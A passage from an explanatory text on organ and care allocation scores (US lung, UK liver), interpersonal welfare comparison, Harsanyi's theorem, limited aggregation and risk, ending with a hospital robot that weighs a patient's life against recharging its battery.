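In November 2025 OPTN's board voted to raise the weight on closeness from 10 to 15. It took the extra 5 points from all the other items by multiplying each of their weights by 85/90, so a weight of 25 became 23.61. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) attributes the change to HRSA's report that lungs were increasingly going to patients out of list order and that the rise coincided with the 2023 score. The board hoped that shorter journeys, and fewer hospitals near the top of each list, would make the order easier to follow.

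The board raised the weight on closeness by half, but it also replaced the scale that converts distance into a rating. Suppose patient A's hospital is 950 nautical miles from the donor and patient B's is 350. Over the five years after a transplant, A can expect to live 1,100 days and B 1,400. All their other points are equal.

| Points | A, 2023 rules | B, 2023 rules | A, since May 2026 | B, since May 2026 |
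|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 14.3 | 7.2 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Later survival | 15.1 | 19.2 | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Closeness | 7.3 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 12.8 |
| Total | 36.7 | 34.9 | 32.2 | 37.7 |

The lungs now go to B. B's lead on closeness has grown about sevenfold, from 1.2 points to 8.3. Anyone who compared only the two lists of weights would miss most of this change.

The lung committee had voted unanimously against changing the points, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient charity. In a letter with other patient groups, the foundation (2026) argues that the problem of lungs going to patients out of order had largely resolved itself. The groups also cite modelling in which moving points from blood type and height to travel increases deaths on the list, particularly among people who are hardest to match. The 2022 simulations, which used a gentler distance scale, also showed an increase,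 with nine more deaths when the weight on closeness rose from 10 to 15.

The board's concern had some basis, though. In *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025) found that lungs given out of order tended to go to less sick recipients. These lungs were also medically complex, so some might otherwise have gone unused. The board's emergency change took effect in May 2026 and lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. Public comment closed on 3 July 2026, after which the board must vote again.

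### Deaths on the lung waiting list

OPTN's *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* reports that in the first year of the new score, the rate at which candidates died or became too sick for a transplant fell by 29 per cent, from 24 to 17 per 100 patient-years. (A patient-year is one patient waiting for one year.) Meanwhile, the median distance between donor and recipient hospitals doubled, from 192 to 385 nautical miles.

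The later figures are less clear. Counting only deaths among adults, the annual report gives a rate of 18.2 per 100 patient-years in 2013, 13.4 in 2023 and 16.2 in 2024. It suggests that the rise in 2024 may be temporary. Under the new score, many of the sickest candidates quickly received lungs, which left a healthier group on the list for a while. Among the sickest, those expected to live less than 210 days of the next year, the rate fell from 214.3 in 2015 to 135.8 in 2024. The new score can't explain all of this drop, because the supply of donors also grew and surgeons carried out a record 3,404 transplants in 2024.

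The score may also serve some patients badly in ways the averages don't show. A candidate whose height rules out half of donors gets 9 per cent of the points available for height, while one whose height rules out nine in ten gets 63 per cent. In 2024 candidates under 150 centimetres received transplants faster than those between 150 and 160, who had the highest death rate of any height group. According to the lung committee's May 2025 meeting summary (OPTN, 2025), candidates with diseases of the lung's blood vessels were more likely to die or become too sick for a transplant, even after a review board had approved extra points for them. The urgency model may underestimate their risk.

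### The UK Transplant Benefit Score

In 2018 the UK began using the Transplant Benefit Score to offer most livers from brain-dead donors to named patients across the country. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the aims were to gain more years of life from each liver and reduce deaths on the list. Two survival models predict how many days of the next five years a patient will live with and without a transplant. The score is the first figure minus the second, so urgency counts only once.

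In a 2024 modelling study, Attia and colleagues note that liver allocation under this scheme had shifted from younger to older patients since 2018, while death rates on the waiting list had become similar across ages and short-term deaths had fallen. They then applied the score to 1,808 people assessed for a transplant in Edinburgh, using synthetic data for some missing details. The table shows medians, so its columns don't subtract exactly.

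| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Older and younger patients were equally ill by standard measures of liver disease, including MELD. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer even when they were too well to meet the usual criteria for joining the list, while many younger patients needed very severe disease to score that high.

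### How the horizon produces the age effect

Most people would expect a 35-year-old to gain more years from a new liver than a 65-year-old. A five-year horizon removes most of that difference, because years after the fifth are not counted. Suppose the younger patient would live 2 years without a transplant and 25 with one, and the older patient would live 6 months without and 12 years with. The table shows how many years each patient gains under different horizons.

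| Horizon | Younger patient | Older patient | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | Older |
| 5 years | 5 − 2 = 3 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 | Older |
| 10 years | 10 − 2 = 8 | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | Older |
| 15 years | 15 − 2 = 13 | 12 − 0.5 = 11.5 | Younger |
| 30 years | 25 − 2 = 23 | 12 − 0.5 = 11.5 | Younger |

The patients' ranking changes at a horizon of 13.5 years. For most of the period before then, the patients differ only in how soon each would die without a transplant.

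The horizon can't produce the age effect by itself. If both patients would die in 6 months without a liver, a five-year score would rank them equally. The older patients in Edinburgh ranked higher because the model also predicted that they would die much sooner without a transplant. Attia and colleagues warn that limited follow-up and biases in the waiting-list data could distort that prediction. A designer who wants to fix the age effect therefore has to check the waiting-list model as well as the horizon.

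No horizon treats all ages alike, so whoever sets it is deciding how much age should matter. A longer horizon would favour younger patients, which some would call unfair to a 65-year-old with severe disease. In the US lung simulations, the new score, which measures later survival over five years, cut the share of recipients aged 65 or over from 36 per cent to between 30 and 33 per cent, though other changes, such as the points for children, contributed.

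### What UK patients have asked for

In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (April 2025), seven patient groups say that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people, and they ask for a review of how the score treats age. They also want an independent expert review of the algorithm and a clear public explanation of it, since patients cannot tell how much each fact about them counts.

Their other main request is to include quality of life. One person, aged 39 at transplant, describes waiting more than three years and being too ill to work by the second year. A score based on survival counts that wait as a success because the patient was alive, and it lowers the patient's priority because they were likely to survive it.

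QALYs are one way to include this. Suppose a year on the waiting list has a quality weight of 0.4 and a year after a transplant 0.9. Over five years, the younger patient in the table above would then gain 5 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.4 = 3.7, and the older one 5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 4.3. The older patient's lead shrinks from 1.5 to 0.6. However, the disability objection to QALYs would then apply too.

The UK scheme makes one allowance for suffering that a survival model does not measure. People who need a liver because of symptoms such as unbearable itching wait on a separate "variant syndrome" list. A random draw sends about 10 per cent of the livers that reach this stage to that list, and the rest go to patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer. The scheme therefore doesn't have to convert a year of itching into days of life, but someone still had to choose the 10 per cent figure.

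The scheme's results are mixed. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, groups patients by the year they joined the list. In each year's group, between 6 and 12 per cent died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme. Survival one year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The period includes the pandemic, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the scheme helped. The service updated the score's estimates in 2022, and in 2023 it removed inpatient status from the models for patients without cancer.

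### Scoring a patient's social value

During the COVID-19 pandemic, computer scientists Saadeh, Saadeh and Almobaideen (2021) published *Whom Should Be Saved?*, which proposed a score for rationing beds and ventilators. Clinicians would rate each patient from 0 to 1 on four criteria: how severe the condition is, the patient's "social value", whether the patient is already receiving the treatment, and evidence that it is working. In the paper's example, a nurse who is the family's only earner might get 0.8 for social value and a single nurse 0.5.

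The program labels each number low, moderate or high and applies rules to the labels. In the five published example rules, priority depends on how many of the four numbers are high. If all four are high, priority is very high, and if only severity is high, priority is low.

Suppose two severely ill people arrive at the same time. Neither has been treated, so both score low on treatment history and improvement. Under the published rules, the one with high social value gets moderate priority and the one with low social value gets low priority, so social value decides who gets the bed when new arrivals are equally ill.

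Giving health workers some priority is defensible, because a nurse who recovers can treat other patients, and the World Health Organization recommends it. But that argument supports a fixed rule for people whose work saves lives in the emergency, not ranking one nurse above another for having a family to support. Saadeh and colleagues themselves cite a warning that assessing people's dependants in a crisis can turn into judging their social worth. They say their system avoids discrimination because it leaves out age and gender, but a clinician's view of a patient's social value can still depend on either, as well as on class, race or disability.

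The US lung score also includes a social judgement, since it gives 4.72 points to anyone who has donated an organ. But donations are recorded and every donor gets the same points, so no doctor has to judge a patient's worth at the bedside.

### The case for an open score

The best defence of allocation scores is that they are more consistent than a doctor's judgement and make their assumptions visible. Someone has to choose between patients whether or not there is a formula. A doctor who chooses by judgement also weighs urgency against benefit, and may unintentionally favour patients who are articulate, well connected or similar to the doctor. With a published formula, each patient can check their points and ask for the reasons behind them. Valapour and colleagues similarly argue that the most important features of organ allocation are social values, not clinical facts, and that building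 the new score was a chance to make those values explicit.

Openness also makes mistakes easier to find and correct. OPTN corrected the points for blood type O within seven months because it was monitoring transplants by blood type and had a specific number to change. If hundreds of doctors had each been slightly less willing to choose type O patients, the same harm could have gone on for years. In the dispute over closeness, the board's decision may be wrong, but its opponents can calculate exactly how it affects each patient and demand that the board reverse it.

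This defence works only if people can see what the formula does, and publishing the formula may not be enough. UK patients say they cannot follow the Transplant Benefit Score, and it took outside researchers to show how strongly it favours older people. A score also ranks only the patients already on its list. In a public comment that OPTN published in May 2026, Neeraj Sinha argues that rewarding urgency encourages doctors to refer patients later, when they are sicker and a transplant may do them less good. If he is right, changing the weights can fix only part of the problem.

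The defence is still strong for the lung score, where nearly every input is a measurement or a recorded fact. It is much weaker for social value, because a clinician chooses the 0.8 and the 0.5 at their own discretion. People can inspect the formula but not the judgement that decides the case, and writing that judgement as a number may spare a doctor from having to explain it.

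## Comparing harm to one person with benefits to others

The lung and liver scores give a day of life the same value for every patient. The designer of a care robot that compares residents' wellbeing has to make a similar assumption, which is harder to justify for feelings than for days of life. Even with that assumption, the designer has to decide whether small benefits to many people can together outweigh a grave harm to one, and whether it matters that the robot itself would cause the harm.

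### What could make one person's 5 equal another's

Suppose a robot has one free hour. By the residents' own ratings out of 10, spending it with Ann would raise her wellbeing from 2 to 4, and spending it with Ben would raise his from 7 to 10. Ben seems to gain more, with 3 points to Ann's 2. But if each rating is only a personal interval scale, doubling all of Ann's numbers loses no information about her. Her gain becomes 4 points, which ranks her above Ben. The ranking therefore fails the relabelling test unless something fixes the size of Ann's unit relative to Ben's.

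The economist Robbins (1932) argued that no evidence could settle how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. If two people disagree about which of two things Ann prefers, they can ask her or watch what she chooses. If Ann and Ben each claim to get more satisfaction than the other, neither method helps, and a blood test "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Robbins imagined someone who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one, and argued that we couldn't prove this false, even if we found it hateful.

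Robbins did not want people to stop making such comparisons. He thought it convenient to assume that people in similar circumstances are equally capable of satisfaction, and believed that modern societies that assume otherwise are unstable. He objected, however, to presenting this assumption as science. In a 1938 comment, reprinted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997), he called the practical implications of the dispute "very slender".

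Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that philosophers and economists have greatly exaggerated the difficulty. Someone with a spare concert ticket can usually tell which friend would enjoy it most. Harsanyi supposes that people respond differently to the same circumstances because of their genes, upbringing and experience. A single function V could then cover everyone:

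utility of a person in a situation = V(the person's circumstances, the person's characteristics).

A program could estimate V from data about many people and then apply it to Ann's or Ben's characteristics. Harsanyi expects significant errors, especially across cultures, but a comparison that may be mistaken is still meaningful. He admits that we can't make the comparison in a few cases, such as judging how much the admirers of an esoteric kind of abstract art really enjoy it. Robbins could object that the program has to put different people's satisfactions on one scale before it can estimate V. That seems right, so Harsanyi's function still depends on the assumption of equal capacity.

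In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing happiness between people by using the smallest increase a person can notice, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If that increase is the unit for everyone, Ann's and Ben's gains become comparable. However, a person who notices finer differences then gets more units from the same hour.

Objective measures avoid some of this. Ten years of life are twice as many as five for anybody, and a hospital can count them. Counting a year of Ann's life the same as a year of Ben's is still a convention, though a good one for a public service that owes both the same concern. The QALY extends the convention by giving full health and death the same two values for every patient. Harsanyi shows why two shared points are enough. If two people are equally well off at each point, the distance between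 the points gives a common unit for all their gains and losses. Someone who doubts that full health is equally good for everyone should therefore doubt every comparison of QALYs between patients.

The comparisons a program must make between people depend on its rule. To choose the larger gain, it must compare differences, such as a gain of 2 for Ann and a gain of 3 for Ben. To help whoever is worse off, it must compare levels, such as Ann's level of 2 and Ben's level of 7. If neither comparison is exact, the program can leave some pairs of options unranked. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) proposes a model that does this. For instance, a designer might be confident only that one of Ann's units is worth between half and twice one of Ben's. Her gain of 2 is then worth between 1 and 4 of his units, so the program can't rank it against his gain of 3. A gain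 of 8 for Ann would be worth at least 4 of his units, so it would rank above his gain.

### What a total of wellbeing stands for

Even if everyone agrees on a common unit, the total a program gets by adding the numbers may not represent anything. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, points out that how good something is for a person is not a number, just as a person's height is not a number. Numbers only represent it, and more than one arithmetic operation can represent the same way of combining two people's good. For example, benefits of 2 and 3 add up to 5. If we relabel every value *x* as e^*x*, the benefits become about 7.4 and 20.1, and their product is about 148.4, which is e⁵. Ranking options by the product of the new numbers gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the old ones. Utilitarianism is therefore a view about how people's good combines, and a computer's ability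 to add two scores is no argument for it.

Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, compares wellbeing with temperature. Two objects at 2 °C don't have a combined temperature of 4 °C, but it makes sense to add up how much each has warmed. Similarly, adding gains and losses in wellbeing within a fixed group requires only a common unit, while adding people's levels of wellbeing also requires a true zero, and Nebel is unsure whether wellbeing has one. Designers of care robots can mostly avoid this problem by scoring changes from a baseline.

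Some rules don't add up people's wellbeing. One of Nebel's examples counts the people who end up above a stated level, and breaks ties in favour of the worst off. A robot could use it to maximise the number of residents free of severe pain. The rule needs only a single ranking of everyone's wellbeing, so it avoids most of Robbins's doubt. But it would leave one resident in agony to help two others who were barely below the stated level.

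### Harsanyi's theorem

The strongest formal argument for adding comes from a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people and a set of options with uncertain outcomes. It has three premises:

1. The overall ranking of the options, from better to worse, obeys expected utility theory.
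2. So does the ranking of the options by how good they are for each person.
3. If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that, with suitable scales for each person's utility, the overall ranking matches

overall value = sum over people of (sum over outcomes of probability × that person's utility).

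A coin toss shows where the addition comes from. Ann and Ben are both seriously ill, and a hospital can choose between two plans.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Both recover | Neither recovers |
| Plan 2 | Only Ann recovers | Only Ben recovers |

Each of them has a one-in-two chance of recovery under either plan, so by premise 3 the plans are equally good. By premise 1, the value of a plan is the average of its two outcomes. It follows that

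value(both) + value(neither) = value(only Ann) + value(only Ben).

Rearranging gives value(both) − value(only Ben) = value(only Ann) − value(neither). So Ann's recovery adds the same amount whether or not Ben recovers, which is what it means for the values to be additive.

The example also shows why someone might reject premise 3. A person who cares about equality may prefer Plan 1, since Ann and Ben then share the same fate. Their children might prefer Plan 2 because it guarantees that one parent recovers. Either preference contradicts the premise. Others reject premise 1. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when two equally ill people need a single treatment, tossing a coin is fairer than choosing one of them outright, although expected utility theory ranks the two procedures equally.

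The theorem also does not determine the weights. Doubling Ann's utilities preserves her ranking but changes the total, so a designer still has to decide how a unit of Ann's utility compares with a unit of Ben's.

Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that the utilities in the theorem, which come from how a person's prospects rank under risk, may not measure wellbeing. This problem arises when a program assigns a value to a state of health. The woman in the earlier example valued her state more highly in a standard gamble than in a time trade-off, and the gamble yields the kind of utility the theorem uses. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "wellbeing" never referred to one precise quantity, so he cannot have measured the wrong one. If Greaves is right, choosing the gamble gives the word a precise meaning. The choice would still change which patient a program treats, so the designer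 should record it.

### Ten thousand headaches

Suppose a program scores a death at 100 and a mild headache at 0.01. Then 10,000 headaches equal one death, and the program would let a person die to spare 10,001 people a headache.

Adjusting the scores doesn't stop enough headaches from outweighing a death, as long as both scores are positive and finite. If a death scores *D* and a headache scores *h*, the headaches outweigh the death once their number exceeds *D*/*h*. With a death at 100 points and a headache at a millionth of a point, it takes just over 100 million people with headaches. Nebel lists the underlying assumption, that enough small amounts can exceed any large one, among the conditions for ordinary addition. If a headache scored 0, the program would never act to cure one. Scoring a death as infinite would give survival strict priority, with the drawbacks described earlier.

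Schönherr (2017) names Alastair Norcross among the philosophers who think that enough headaches can outweigh a life, and Voorhoeve, Dale Dorsey and Larry Temkin among those who deny it. Norcross has pointed out that a lower speed limit would save lives and only slightly inconvenience millions of drivers, yet few people think it wrong to keep the present limit. This is a good example, although the drivers who save time also share the risk, while the people with headaches would risk nothing.

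The main objection to adding up harms and benefits across people is that it ignores the *separateness of persons*, a phrase associated with John Rawls and Robert Nozick. A woman may sensibly accept a painful operation for many comfortable years, because she will enjoy those years herself. If other people get the comfort instead, she is not compensated for her pain, but the total is the same in both cases.

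In 1977, John Taurek imagined having a drug that one man needs in full, while five other people could each survive on a fifth of it. Taurek would toss a coin to decide who gets it, because each of the six stands to lose only his or her own life, and nobody suffers five deaths. When everyone faces death, a program that followed Taurek would need no scores, only a list of the groups and a random number, and it would give one person the same chance of being saved as a group of a million.

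In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon judges an action by whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it. Each objection must come from a single person, so a program following this theory would compare the strongest individual claim on each side. Scanlon lets numbers break ties. If one person faces death on one side and two on the other, the program should save the two, because a coin toss would treat the second person's presence as making no difference.

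Scanlon also suggests that a lesser harm may count against a greater one if it is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater harm. This suggestion has become the basis of limited aggregation. Tomlin (2017) remarks in *On Limited Aggregation* that Scanlon faces a challenge in fitting it into the rest of his theory.

### Limited aggregation as an algorithm

The best-known version comes from Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, who calls it Aggregate Relevant Claims. A program could follow it in five steps:

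1. List everyone whose wellbeing is at stake, and what each option would do for them.
2. Score the strength of each person's claim. It is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off the person would otherwise be.
3. For each claim, find the strongest claim that competes with it, meaning that the program can't satisfy both.
4. Discard the claim if it is too weak relative to that competitor.
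5. Add up the remaining claims for each option and choose the highest total.

Suppose a program can help only one of three groups. It gives a claim to be saved from death a strength of 100, from severe impairment 17, and from mild impairment 4. A claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor. These figures are invented, but they fit the assumptions in Tomlin's examples, where preventing ten severe impairments outweighs preventing one death, and preventing ten mild impairments outweighs preventing one severe impairment, but claims to be saved from mild impairment don't count against a claim to be saved from death.

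| Group | Plain total | Strongest competitor | Cut-off | Total that counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 person facing death | 100 | 17 | 1.7 | 100 |
| B: 10 facing severe impairment | 170 | 100 | 10 | 170 |
| C: 100 facing mild impairment | 400 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

A program that used limited aggregation would save B, one that used a plain sum would save C, and one that satisfied the strongest claim would save A. The choice of method therefore determines whom the program saves, even when everyone agrees on all the scores.

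The result depends mostly on step 4, and the tenth used in this example is arbitrary. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2015) offers a test in which a man can use his own resources either to avoid a harm to himself or to save a stranger's life. He may put himself first if the harm is paraplegia, so paraplegia is relevant to death, but not if it is a headache, so headaches are irrelevant. John Halstead objects that modifications like this are ad hoc unless there is some reason to accept them besides the answers they were designed to give. Voorhoeve replies that the normal way to support a moral principle is to show that it explains confident judgements and fits with deeper ideals.

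The test sorts clear cases well, but it doesn't supply the numerical cut-off that a program requires. With a cut-off of 10, a program would ignore a million claims of strength 9.9 but count a million of strength 10.1 in full. A small error in the estimated severity of a condition could therefore reverse the result for a whole population.

### Adding a third option

Without group A, the strongest claim competing with C's is 17, and the cut-off falls to 1.7. C's claims then count, and C beats B by 400 to 170. When A is present, the program saves B instead, so the dying person's presence moves the help from C to B without helping that person.

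The pairwise comparisons also form a cycle, in which B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C. Giving each group a single score can't represent this, because numerical scores always produce a transitive ranking.

Voorhoeve and Frances Kamm, who has defended a similar view since the 1990s, reply that A's presence changes what the other choices mean. Letting someone die to prevent mild impairments would show disrespect for that person, but letting them die to prevent severe impairments would not. Tomlin finds this convincing. On this view, though, a program's list of options matters morally. If an ambulance can't reach A in time, A should come off the list before the program compares B with C, because a person whom nothing can help has no claim under step 1.

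### Adding people to a group

Tomlin found a more serious problem with groups whose members face different harms. Step 3 can be read in two ways. Under the rule he calls Anchor by Competition, the program compares each claim with the strongest claim on the opposing side. Under Anchor by Strength, it compares each claim with the strongest claim on either side.

Each rule fails in a different case. The table uses the same strengths as before.

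| | Group A | Group B | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, before | 1 death: 100 | 6 severe: 102 | B |
| People added | 1 mild | 1 billion mild | |
| Anchor by Competition | 100 + 4 = 104 | 102 + 0 = 102 | A |
| Case 2, before | 100 mild: 400 | 10 severe: 170 | A |
| People added | 1 death | None | |
| Anchor by Strength | 100 + 0 = 100 | 170 | B |

In Case 1, the single mild impairment in A counts because it competes only with severe impairments, but the billion mild impairments in B do not count because they compete with a death. Adding far more people to B therefore makes the program abandon B. In Case 2, a lifeboat crew is on its way to 100 people with mild impairments when it learns that a dying person is with them. The dying person's claim makes the claims of the other 100 irrelevant, so the program tells the crew to turn round.

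Each rule gives the right answer in the case the other gets wrong. Tomlin considers a third rule that gives the right answer in both cases, under which a type of claim that is irrelevant on one side is irrelevant on both. But this rule applies only to claims of exactly equal strength. If the lone person added to A in Case 1 has a claim of 3.9 instead of 4, that claim still counts, and the program again saves A. Such near matches would be common if scores had decimals.

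In 2018, Joe Horton described a related difficulty as a "fatal dilemma". Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* explains it with four kinds of loss: death, paraplegia, loss of a limb and loss of a finger. Each loss counts as much as two of the next kind down, so one death counts as much as eight lost fingers. A smaller loss is relevant to a larger one only if it is at most two places below it, so a lost finger is irrelevant to a death.

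A hospital director must choose between helping Ward A, with one dying patient, and Ward B, with 1,000 people who will each lose a finger. The director should choose Ward A. Then 100 people facing paraplegia arrive in Ward A, and five people facing the loss of a limb arrive in Ward B. Ward A has gained more people than Ward B, and their claims are stronger, yet some versions of limited aggregation now favor Ward B. These versions match claims in turn, a method that van Gils (2019) calls sequential claims-matching. If harms are measured in lost fingers, the five limbs count as 10 and outweigh the death, which counts as 8. The 1,000 fingers then outweigh the 100 cases of paraplegia, which count as 400.

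Other versions still favor Ward A, but they face the other half of the dilemma. In separate comparisons, saving five limbs takes priority over preventing one death, and saving 1,000 fingers takes priority over preventing 100 cases of paraplegia. But if the death and paraplegia cases are in one ward and the limb and finger cases are in another, the ward with the death and paraplegia cases takes priority.

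Hart calls the switch to Ward B devastating but avoidable, and would reject any version of limited aggregation that makes it. But nobody who accepts limited aggregation can avoid the reversal in the merged wards. The same four groups can also form other pairs, in which preventing one death takes priority over saving 1,000 fingers, and preventing 100 cases of paraplegia takes priority over saving five limbs. Whatever a program chooses for the merged wards, its choice will conflict with one of the two sets of separate results.

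Hart replies that combinations often behave this way. A football team can be worse than its opponents even if each player is better than the corresponding opponent, because players affect one another. On limited aggregation, claims also affect one another, since whether a lost finger counts depends on whether someone else's life is at stake. This defence is reasonable, but a dispatch program that decides two linked requests separately can reach the opposite result from one that decides them together, so the designer has to justify how the program groups its decisions.

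### What people judge

Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students and members of a philosophers' mailing list. They answered whether there is any number of people one should save from paraplegia instead of saving one young adult's life, and then the same question about saving people from a mild headache lasting a day.

| | Some number of headaches is enough | No number of headaches is enough |
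|---|---|---|
| Some number of paraplegias is enough | 4.1% | 63.9% |
| No number of paraplegias is enough | 0.8% | 31.2% |

Only 4.1 per cent gave the pair of answers that a plain sum requires. Nearly two thirds gave the pair that fits limited aggregation, and almost a third would always save the life. Voorhoeve warns that the sample doesn't represent the public and probably doesn't represent philosophers in general, because people interested in the topic were more likely to answer. The respondents also judged simple cases with two uniform groups. They didn't see Tomlin's lifeboat case, which might have made some of them reconsider.

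The answers are also relevant to the person trade-off surveys that health economists use. A respondent who thinks that no number of patients would be enough cannot give a figure, and a researcher who leaves out these respondents will overestimate support for adding up benefits across people.

### Killing and letting die

The theories so far concern whom to help. Tomlin points out that even someone who would prevent enough headaches instead of saving a life need not think it permissible to kill someone to prevent them. A standard example is a surgeon who could save several patients by killing a healthy man and transplanting his organs. Simply adding up the harms and benefits would give killing him the better score if it saved at least two patients.

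One solution is to add a penalty for killing. Suppose each death scores −100 and killing someone scores a further −1,000. Killing the man then scores −1,100, so the program would not kill him to save eleven patients but would kill him to save twelve. It would also kill him to cure 110,001 headaches. A larger penalty only raises the number of patients or headaches needed, as in Hooker and Kim's example of the manager and the shareholders.

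Unlike prohibitions, penalties also add up. If a program subtracts 1,000 for every killing by anyone, it will kill one person to prevent two murders. The designer can restrict the penalty to the program's own killings, but the program may then kill one person today to stop itself from killing two tomorrow.

A prohibition on killing works as a filter that removes every option involving killing, so the program scores only those that remain. This is the strict priority described earlier, and it has similar drawbacks. Nearly every medical treatment carries some risk of death, so the designer must specify how likely a death has to be before an action counts as killing. The designer must also specify what the program does if the filter removes every option.

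*Threshold deontology* is the view that a prohibition holds until enough is at stake. The table compares the penalty of 1,000 with a prohibition and with a threshold of 1,000 lives.

| Reason to kill one person | Penalty | Prohibition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| To save 12 lives | Kills | Refuses | Refuses |
| To cure 110,001 headaches | Kills | Refuses | Refuses |
| To save 1,000 lives | Kills | Refuses | May kill |

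A designer could choose a penalty that 1,000 lives are just enough to outweigh, but it would still differ from a threshold of 1,000 lives. Enough headaches will outweigh any penalty, while a threshold can be set to count only lives. The threshold looks arbitrary, though. The program must refuse to kill when 999 people are in danger but may kill when 1,000 are, so anyone who wants to save the 999 has a reason to put another person in danger.

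All three methods require the program to distinguish doing harm from allowing it, and that distinction depends on the baseline. Suppose a hospital program moves a ventilator from one patient to another with a better chance of survival. The program has killed the first patient if the baseline is keeping the ventilator, but has stopped saving them if the baseline is having no ventilator. Doctors and ethicists disagree about this case, so the designer can't rely on the program to derive the answer from the facts.

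### Risk beforehand and harm afterwards

Usually nobody knows in advance who will be harmed. People who take the *ex ante* view judge an action by each person's chances of harm and benefit beforehand, while those who take the *ex post* view judge it by the harms that people will actually suffer, whoever they turn out to be.

Suppose that 1,000 people each have a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. The risk could take several forms.

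| How the risk falls | Chance that someone dies | Most people who could die |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk is independent | 63% | 1,000 |
| Exactly one person will die | 100% | 1 |
| Either everyone dies or no one does | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The expected number of deaths is one in every row, so a plain sum gives the same answer on either view: 1,000 × 0.001 × 100 = 100. The two views give different answers under limited aggregation and under any theory that gives weight to equality.

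Suppose the program can either remove a 0.001 risk of death for each of 1,000 people or save one other person from severe impairment, a claim of strength 17. On the ex ante view, each of the 1,000 has a claim of 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. This is below the cut-off of 1.7, so the program discards all 1,000 claims and prevents the impairment. According to Tomlin, Michael Otsuka uses Kamm's principle similarly to explain why many people's small risks of death should not be added together against one person's certain and serious harm. On the ex post view, if exactly one of the 1,000 will die, that person has a claim of 100, so the program removes the risk.

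The argument for the ex post view is that not knowing who the victim will be shouldn't matter so much. If the victim's name were known, that person would have a claim of 100 even on the ex ante view. But it is already certain that there will be a victim, and a name adds no information about how bad the death is. Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve similarly argue that we should decide as we would with full information.

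The ex post view also has a problem, because it can forbid something that is good for everyone beforehand. For example, a pill might cure a headache but kill one user in a million. With the scores used earlier, each user gains 0.01 and bears an expected loss of 0.0001, so taking it is a good bet. If ten million people take it, about ten will die. An ex post program that applies limited aggregation compares about ten deaths with only headaches, so it withholds the pill from all ten million people, even though each would be better off with the chance to take it.

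The views also require different data. An ex ante program needs each person's probability of each harm. An ex post program needs data on how those probabilities are linked, so that it can list the possible outcomes, apply its rule to each and weight the results. These links are harder to estimate than the probabilities themselves. Rules for sharing risk among road users and the scoring scheme called the Metric of Evil also require a choice between these views, usually with less data than a hospital has.

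Repeated decisions sharpen the conflict. A robot that considers one user at a time will hand over the pill ten million times, because each user's benefit outweighs that user's risk, while a health service that considers the whole policy ex post will refuse. Horton argues that limited aggregation gives unacceptable answers in a series of risky choices. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) shows that the same problem arises without risk, and attributes it to the principles that connect single choices with the series. Wu argues that these principles also conflict with common intuitions about options on a par and about people's freedom to favour themselves.

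Wu may be right about people, who make such choices rarely and separately. A designer cannot use this reply as easily, because the same program will make the choice ten million times and the designer can predict the ten deaths before releasing it.

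## Robots and vehicles that divide risk between people

A hospital robot with a limited battery may have to choose between saving one patient now and recharging so that it can save others later. Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, imagine a robot that serves up to three patients in separate rooms. Travelling drains its battery, and once it starts recharging it can't stop until the battery is full. Patients may call it for anything from a glass of water to resuscitation. The robot isn't told which task a call is for, because patients who could set their own priority might always choose the highest. It has only a probability for each task, and it can either answer the call or recharge.

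The simplest decision model picks the option with the higher expected utility, given the robot's information. The designer rewards completed tasks and penalises a flat battery. If the reward for saving a life is larger than the penalty for a flat battery, the robot will run its battery down to save someone, which seems right.

Now suppose the robot is beside a patient whose heart has stopped. It has enough power to resuscitate him but not to reach the charger afterwards. If it recharges first, he will die, but it can expect to carry out 1.5 other resuscitations later in the shift. With a life worth 100 and a flat battery −10, resuscitating him scores 100 − 10 = 90 and recharging scores 150. Recharging still scores higher if a life is worth 1,000, by 1,500 to 990.

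Baum and colleagues conclude that the robot "ought not to weight lives that way". They say some ethicists would put the life at stake now first. Even those who disagree would probably not want anyone to build such a robot, because people who saw it turn away from a dying patient towards its charger would stop trusting it.

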